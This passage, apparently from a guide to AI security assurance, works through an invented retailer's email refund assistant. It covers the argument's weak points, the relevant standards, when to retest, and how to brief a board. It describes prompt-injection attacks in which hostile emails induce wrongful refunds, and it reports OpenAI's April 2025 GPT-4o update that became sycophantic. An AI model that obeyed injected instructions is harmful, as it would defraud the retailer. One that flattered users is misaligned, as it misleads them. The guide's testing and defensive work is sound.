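The cap also does little to limit the total loss from an attack that nobody notices. A loss of £2,000 a day adds up to £60,000 in 30 days and £730,000 in a year, far above the retailer's £12,000 estimate of refund fraud in a bad year. The team needs an alert when refunds approach the cap, and someone to investigate it the same day.

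### What would defeat the argument

A defeater is a fact that would break the argument even if all the evidence offered for it were true. The team should list every defeater it can think of and find evidence against each.

| Defeater | What could happen | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests | The total stands at £1,900, two £100 requests each find room, and both go through | A test that sends many requests at once |
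| Separate counters | Two copies of the tool each allow £2,000 | Proof that all copies share one total |
| Repeated payments | The payment company times out, the tool tries again, and the customer receives the money twice | A daily comparison with the bank's records |
| Changed settings | An employee raises the cap for an accomplice | A rule that a second person must approve changes, and a log of them |
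| Reset at midnight | An attacker takes £2,000 just before midnight and £2,000 just after | A cap on any 24-hour period |
| Another way to pay | A later version of the assistant can issue gift vouchers | A list of the assistant's tools for each release |

According to the retailer's threat model, no second person checks changes to the refund tool's settings, so the last statement in the design branch is false until someone adds that check.

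The claim is also too broad. A hostile email might make the assistant send a fraudulent link or reveal order records, which could cost far more than £2,000. Staff might also be fooled into approving a refund after the cap has stopped automatic ones. The definition of "loss" excludes these outcomes, but a busy reader may read only the claim. A better claim would be "Injected emails cannot make the assistant refund more than £2,000 a day without staff approval." Leaks need a separate case, perhaps based on restricting the assistant to one customer's order at a time.

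### The criticism that assurance cases are one-sided

Safety engineers used assurance cases, usually called safety cases, long before AI developers did, and one accident shows how such a case can fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as paperwork.

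Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the criticism more general in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion and overlook the rest. She wants them to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Defenders reply that critics can at least challenge a written argument. If the retailer published only "0 of 400", readers would have to guess how that result led it to release the assistant, and the bias would be harder to spot. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes the search for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong, part of the case.

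These replies are convincing only if someone has the time and authority to find fault. The retailer could ask a reviewer who didn't write the case to spend two days trying to make the dummy refund tool pay £2,001 without approval. The case should record every attempt, failed or successful, and the release should wait if one succeeds. The criticism is most serious for claims that nobody can check this directly, such as "the assistant treats customers fairly".

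### What laws and standards ask for

As Owotogbe and colleagues summarise it, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently. The Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the testing methods, robustness metrics, security measures, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A report with the fields above would supply much of this documentation.

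The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They may well not apply to the retailer's systems, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, and it doesn't mention refunds.

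ETSI's European standard on AI security, EN 304 223, dates from December 2025 and developed from an ETSI (2025) specification with 13 principles divided into 72 more detailed ones. The standard asks developers to document their data, models and prompts, in addition to the duties to retest after major updates and to pass on unresolved threats. The Estonian catalogue entry for the standard lists no EU directive or regulation that it supports, so a company shouldn't present compliance with the standard as compliance with the AI Act.

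NIST's guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments", and an initial public draft is due to follow (Farmer and Abutouq, *Jana Farmer and Yusef Abutouq Cybersecurity Insight*). The retailer can borrow ideas from the preliminary draft, but a contract that requires compliance with it would refer to a text that may change.

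Three international standards from ISO and IEC are also relevant:

- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets them, but the certificate doesn't show that a particular application resists attack.
- ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal, mathematical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It is of little use for the refund assistant, because the retailer doesn't hold the model.
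- ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (2022) sets out the structure of an assurance case, for any kind of system.

### When to test again

One practitioner in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues described robustness as valid only for a specific context and time. Another warned against reassessing a system after every minor change. The team can use the assurance case to see which part of the argument a change affects, which helps the retailer avoid both relying on outdated evidence and reassessing the system unnecessarily.

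| Trigger | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | The provider releases a new version | The hostile emails, with some new ones, and the genuine requests |
| Changed prompt | The retailer tells the assistant to be more generous | The same tests |
| Changed tool | The assistant gains the power to issue vouchers | The tests of the £100 limit and the cap, and the search for other ways to pay |
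| New data source | The assistant starts to read product reviews | The threat model for that source, then tests with instructions planted in reviews |
| New supplier | A different company processes the refunds | The tests for repeated payments, and the review of the contract |
| New attack | Researchers publish a way past similar filters | That attack, adapted to the retailer's filter |
| Incident | A customer gets a wrongful refund | The customer's email, before and after the repair, and variations on it |

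Replacing the refund tool requires a new test of the cap, but replacing only the model doesn't, because the tool's code hasn't changed.

The provider might change the model without telling anyone, so the report also needs an expiry date, such as three months after the test. The nightly run of fixed prompts could reveal some of these changes sooner. When a trigger occurs, the product owner should mark the affected result as lapsed and decide whether the assistant can keep making automatic refunds until the new test finishes.

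## How to explain the result to people who are not specialists

A test report is for people who want to check the work. Most people who act on a result will never read the report. They need a short account that starts from the decision they have to make.

### Which facts would change the decision

The retailer can launch the updated refund assistant, launch it with limits, or delay it. The team can work out what to tell each audience by asking which facts would change that audience's decision.

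The difference between a 0.1% and a 0.7% success rate for hostile emails matters little to the board, because the refund tool stops automatic refunds at £2,000 a day either way. The confidence interval can go in an appendix. The risk that an email could expose customers' records matters far more, since a leak could cost £2m. The team hasn't tested for leaks, and the board needs to hear that early.

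| Audience | Must know | Can skip | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Which limits the result depends on, and which changes cancel it | The statistical formulas | A pass also covers later versions |
| Board | The largest plausible loss, what nobody tested, and the choice it has to make | Names of attacks and test methods | "No attack succeeded" means that none can |
| Purchasing manager | Whether the provider's tests resemble the retailer's use | How the model works | The provider's attack success rate will apply to the refund assistant |
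| Customer | What the assistant can see, and how to report a suspicious reply | Attack success rates | Every link in a reply is genuine |
| Regulator | The claim, the evidence for it and the limits of both | The commercial case for the assistant | A good test result proves legal compliance |
| Insurer | The cap, past losses, and how quickly the retailer would notice an attack | The wording of individual emails | The daily cap limits the total loss |

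The last column is a judgement, not a research finding. The retailer can check it by asking someone in another department to read a draft and explain it back.

### Percentages and natural frequencies

Most experiments on explaining risk come from medicine, climate science and official statistics, so their results may not fully apply to a board reading about an AI system. The best-known experiments compare percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts that follow a single group of cases from start to finish.

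*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with two groups of 24 physicians. The first group learned that 0.3% of people have bowel cancer, that a screening test detects 50% of cases, and that it wrongly flags 3% of healthy people. Their estimates of the chance that a patient with a positive result had cancer ranged from 1% to 99%, and only one physician came close to the right answer, about 5%. The second group received the same facts as natural frequencies, and 16 of the 24 got it right.

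Counts make the calculation easier. Of 10,000 people, 30 have cancer, and 15 of those test positive. About 299 of the 9,970 people without cancer also test positive, so only 15 of the roughly 314 people who test positive have cancer.

Managers also benefit from natural frequencies, but less. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015) reports that 259 management students and 181 executives solved 19.7% of business problems that used percentages and 38.8% of similar problems that used natural frequencies, so most answers were wrong even in the better format. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports a much larger improvement, from 21% to 87%, among 160 gynaecologists after they were trained to convert one format into the other. A board won't sit through a training course, so the presenter should do the calculation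 for them.

Suppose the retailer's email filter catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. The mailbox receives 20,000 emails a month, of which perhaps 50 are hostile. The filter flags 45 of those and about 200 genuine ones, so more than four in five flagged emails come from honest customers. A director who saw only the percentages could easily conclude that most flagged emails are hostile.

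Writing "1 in 10" instead of "10%" doesn't show the reader how the groups fit together. For simple results, the format seems to matter little. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which nearly 3,000 US adults read about a drug's benefits and harms in one of five numerical formats. They averaged between 13 and 14 correct answers to 18 questions. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* likewise found no significant difference in understanding between percentages and frequencies. However, *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) favours natural frequencies for describing what a treatment achieves, so the question isn't settled. The retailer should use counts wherever a reader has to combine two rates, and can otherwise use whichever format is shorter.

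People also judge a result differently depending on whether it is worded as good news or bad news. In a Swiss study, doctors and recent hospital patients judged a new drug from an imaginary trial. Some read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one, while others read the same results as death rates. The wording biased the doctors about as much as the patients, according to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011), so technical knowledge may not protect readers from the effect. Participants made the most accurate decisions when they saw survival, deaths and the relative reduction in deaths together. A fair brief would therefore say both that a filter blocks 99% of hostile emails and that one in 100 gets through.

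### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Security teams may leave out the range around a result for fear of looking unsure of their work. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this fear with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

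Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range (0.03) and fell slightly with the sentence (0.21). The researchers then varied a live BBC News article on unemployment and questioned 1,531 of its readers. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with Covid-19 figures and 10,519 people.

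Doubling or halving the width of the range didn't change how uncertain participants thought a figure was. Most people probably can't tell whether a range is wide without context, so the retailer should say what each end would mean. For example, even at 3.2%, the top of the range before the filter, refund fraud would have cost far less than card fraud.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies of environmental risk, in which between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The British participants were also judging official statisticians, who gain little from a particular unemployment figure. A board may be more suspicious of a team reporting on its own company's product. Still, the evidence gives the retailer little reason to hide a range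 and some reason to replace "results may vary" with numbers.

### How differently people read "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means at least 90%, and "unlikely" means 33% or less. David Budescu and colleagues asked over 11,000 people in 24 countries what sentences containing these words meant. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham, Budescu's university. Only 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning, rising to 40% when the sentences included the numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

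Professionals also disagree about what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. Official scales differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–100% for the IPCC and 60–90% for NATO.

A lack of objections is weak evidence that people understand the wording, because people who misunderstand a word don't usually know it. Yet Verma, Howgego and Padma report that N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no need for change because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the wording.

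The retailer's team estimates a 0.5% to 2% chance of a leak of customer records each year. If the team only calls the leak "unlikely", one director may think of 1% and another of 20%, which is at least ten times too high. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to put a range beside each word and to narrow it where the data allow, so the team could write "unlikely (0.5% to 2% a year)". The University of Oregon's *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks* suggests giving a risk over the whole period that matters to the reader, such as the 5% to 18% chance of a leak in ten years.

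### Studies closer to machine learning security

*Panda or not Panda* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) presents ADVEx, an interactive display that shows how slight changes to a picture fool an image classifier. Users strengthen the attack with a slider and watch the model's accuracy fall. Twelve people at a university, who knew some machine learning but little about attacks, took a quiz before and after using it. The researchers excluded two who did badly on basic questions. The other ten raised their average score on the topics ADVEx teaches from 50% to 93%. Seven specialists also tried the tool, and all of them thought it would help learners.

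The study had no comparison group, so a good textbook chapter might have worked as well. The participants were also unlike most company directors. The slider could still be useful to the retailer if it controlled the number of emails an attacker sends instead of the strength of the attack. On the least favourable reading of the 400 clean tests, the chance of at least one wrongful refund would rise from under 1% with one email to 7% with ten, 31% with 50 and 53% with 100. Moving the slider would show a director how a small risk per email grows into a large one as an attacker sends more emails.

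Technical colleagues may need explanations too. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and the threats to them. Many confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. When the researchers mentioned backdoors, for example, one participant thought of malicious code in a Python library, not poisoning. Seven of the 15 doubted that attackers had the motive or ability, and four saw the problem as someone else's responsibility.

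Fifteen people can't represent an industry, but their doubts show that an explanation has to cover who would attack the system and why. "A customer could get £100 by hiding instructions in an email" is therefore clearer than "The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection", because it includes the attacker and the motive and uses no technical terms.

### Scores, grades, demonstrations and scenarios

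| Format | What a reader gains | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, such as 99% | A quick way to follow the same test over time | What the percentage counts, and how often attackers can retry |
| Letter or word grade | An easy first comparison between products | Differences within a grade, and threats outside the test |
| Traffic light | A sign of where to look first | The size of the loss, and who chose the cut-offs |
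| Live demonstration | Proof that an attack can work | How often it works |
| Scenario with a loss range | The consequences in money | Other scenarios, and the guesses behind the range |
| Claim with its limits | What the evidence supports | Little, but it takes longer to read |

The first full version of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers to test prompts and assigns one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". A "Good" system gives between half and one and a half times as many harmful answers as a reference system, so one product can give three times as many as another with the same grade. The grade can help a purchasing manager rule out weak models, but it doesn't measure wrongful refunds.

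A demonstration is the best answer to a director who doubts that anyone could fool the assistant. The team could send one of the six emails that worked before the fix to a test copy of the old version, and let the board watch the dummy tool approve £80. A vivid attack can distract the board from more expensive problems, such as the card fraud that the model misses, which already costs the retailer £200,000 a year but gives the board nothing to watch. The presenter should follow the demonstration immediately with the count of successful attacks, which was 6 of 400. A demonstration in which the attack fails is very weak evidence of robustness, because the presenter chose the attack.

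For a decision about money, a scenario with a loss range is usually more useful than a score. A director who reads "An attacker takes £2,000 a day until someone notices" knows to ask how long it would take to notice. A traffic-light rating has the same faults as a coloured risk matrix.

### The same board brief, written badly and well

Here is a poor brief on the refund assistant. The brief is invented, like the retailer.

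> Refund assistant: security test passed
>
> The refund assistant is 99% secure. We ran 400 tests and no attacks succeeded. The new filter stops prompt injection, and the remaining risk is low. We ask the board to note this result.

A better version still fits on one page:

> We ask the board to let the updated refund assistant pay refunds without staff approval for three months, up to £100 each and £2,000 a day in total. Before it starts, we would limit its access to the orders of the customer it is answering, and require a second person to approve any change to the refund limits. In our first test, 6 of 400 hostile emails produced a wrongful refund. After we added a filter, none of 400 similar emails did. A persistent attacker might still succeed. If someone sent 50 emails like these, we can't rule out a chance of up to about 3 in 10 that at least one would work. Emails written to beat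 the filter, which we did not test, might do better. The refund tool stops automatic refunds at £2,000 a day even if attackers fool the AI every time, so an attack that nobody noticed for 30 days could cost £60,000. Staff will investigate on the same day if refunds approach the limit. We also did not test for false links in replies, leaks of customer records, or delays to genuine customers. We put the chance of a leak at 0.5% to 2% a year, at a cost of £0.5m to £2m, and limiting the assistant's access to orders should reduce this risk. Alternatively, staff could approve every refund, which would be slower for customers, or we could delay the launch by about four weeks to finish the missing tests. The approval would end after three months, or sooner if the provider changes the model.

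| Poor version | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "99% secure" | It doesn't say 99% of what | Counts of emails, and the chance over 50 tries |
| "No successful attacks" | It leaves out the six earlier successes and the kind of email | Results before and after the fix, for "similar emails" |
| "Stops prompt injection" | The test didn't include emails written to beat the filter | A plain statement that an attacker might still succeed |
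| "The remaining risk is low" | Directors will disagree about what "low" means | £2,000 a day, or £60,000 over 30 days |
| Nothing about gaps | Readers will assume that the test covered everything | Four untested matters, and an estimate for the most expensive |
| "Note this result" | Nobody has to decide or accept anything | A request with limits, conditions, alternatives and an end date |

The "99%" has a basis, because the clean tests suggest that over 99% of similar emails would fail. But if the words "of similar emails" are left out, a director may draw conclusions that the test doesn't support: that the assistant is safe from 99% of attackers, or that 1% of the 20,000 monthly emails, which is 200 a month, end in a wrongful refund.

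The six earlier successes make the team look less competent, but the board needs to know about them because they show that the attack is real and that the test could detect it. The better version also puts the request first, so a director who stops after two paragraphs will still know what the choice is.

The brief lists leaks and false links separately so that nobody takes £2,000 as the most the assistant could cost in a day.

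### Hard questions

When the director asks "Is it safe?", the security lead can give a more useful answer than yes or no, such as, "For refunds, I think the risk is acceptable with the daily cap. For customer records, I don't know yet, because we haven't tested that." It is better to admit not knowing than to give a confident "yes" that the director will remember after a leak. If the director still wants a yes or no, the lead can ask what loss would count as unsafe and answer for that loss.

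Answering "Is it safer than the rival product?" requires testing both products under the same conditions, and even that may not give a clear answer. Suppose the retailer sends 400 emails to each product, and the rival pays three wrongful refunds while the retailer's own assistant pays none. If the two were equally vulnerable, all three refunds would still come from the rival about one time in eight. An accurate answer would be, "Ours did slightly better, but the difference could be luck."

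A director may also ask why the team wants to launch before it has finished testing. The team can answer that if the retailer waited four weeks, it would learn more about how often refunds go wrong, but the £2,000 cap would stay the same. If the team couldn't restrict access to customer records before launch, it would have a good reason to delay.

### When someone asks for a softer version

Requests to soften a finding often sound reasonable. A product manager might ask the team to move "what we did not test" to an appendix, or to call the untested attacks "future work". The team should accept edits that make the brief shorter or clearer, but refuse any that remove the counts, the gaps or the largest plausible loss, since a director could decide differently without them. As a simple rule, the person who ran the test must approve the final wording, and any disagreement goes to the board with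 the brief, so the product manager has to argue the point openly. Owotogbe and colleagues also expect an audit to state the scope and limits of its judgement, so removing the scope and limits would leave the retailer with weaker evidence later.

People can also discount an inconvenient finding because it has no number attached, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. While the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. It released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic.

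OpenAI described the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and said that in future it would block a launch over such concerns even when the measurements looked good. This is the company's own account, written with hindsight, and it doesn't show how often testers' vague worries prove unfounded. But OpenAI had the warning before the launch and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. If one of the retailer's testers thinks that some replies contain odd links, the brief should list that concern under the untested matters, even though nobody has counted them.

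### Who signs for the residual risk

Whoever signs for the residual risk should be able to spend money on reducing it and to switch the assistant off. The security team can describe the risk, but it shouldn't sign, because it doesn't control the budget that would pay for the losses or decide whether the benefits justify them. At the retailer, the product owner could accept losses up to an agreed amount, such as £60,000. The board has to decide about leaks, because a £2m loss would exceed the £500,000 limit it set for a single event.

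The signed record can be short, but it should name the risk, the largest expected loss, the conditions, the person responsible and the date the approval ends. It should also say what would cancel the approval early, such as refunds reaching the cap on two days in the same week. Naming a person matters because the start-up interviews showed that people readily assume security is another team's job.

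Insurance can repay some of the money, but someone at the retailer still has to accept whatever the policy excludes. The board can risk the retailer's own £2,000 a day, but it can't accept the risk of a data leak on behalf of customers, who would be harmed by it and aren't in the meeting. The board's approval doesn't remove the retailer's legal duties to those customers, so it should insist on the restriction to one customer's orders even if the expected loss looks affordable.
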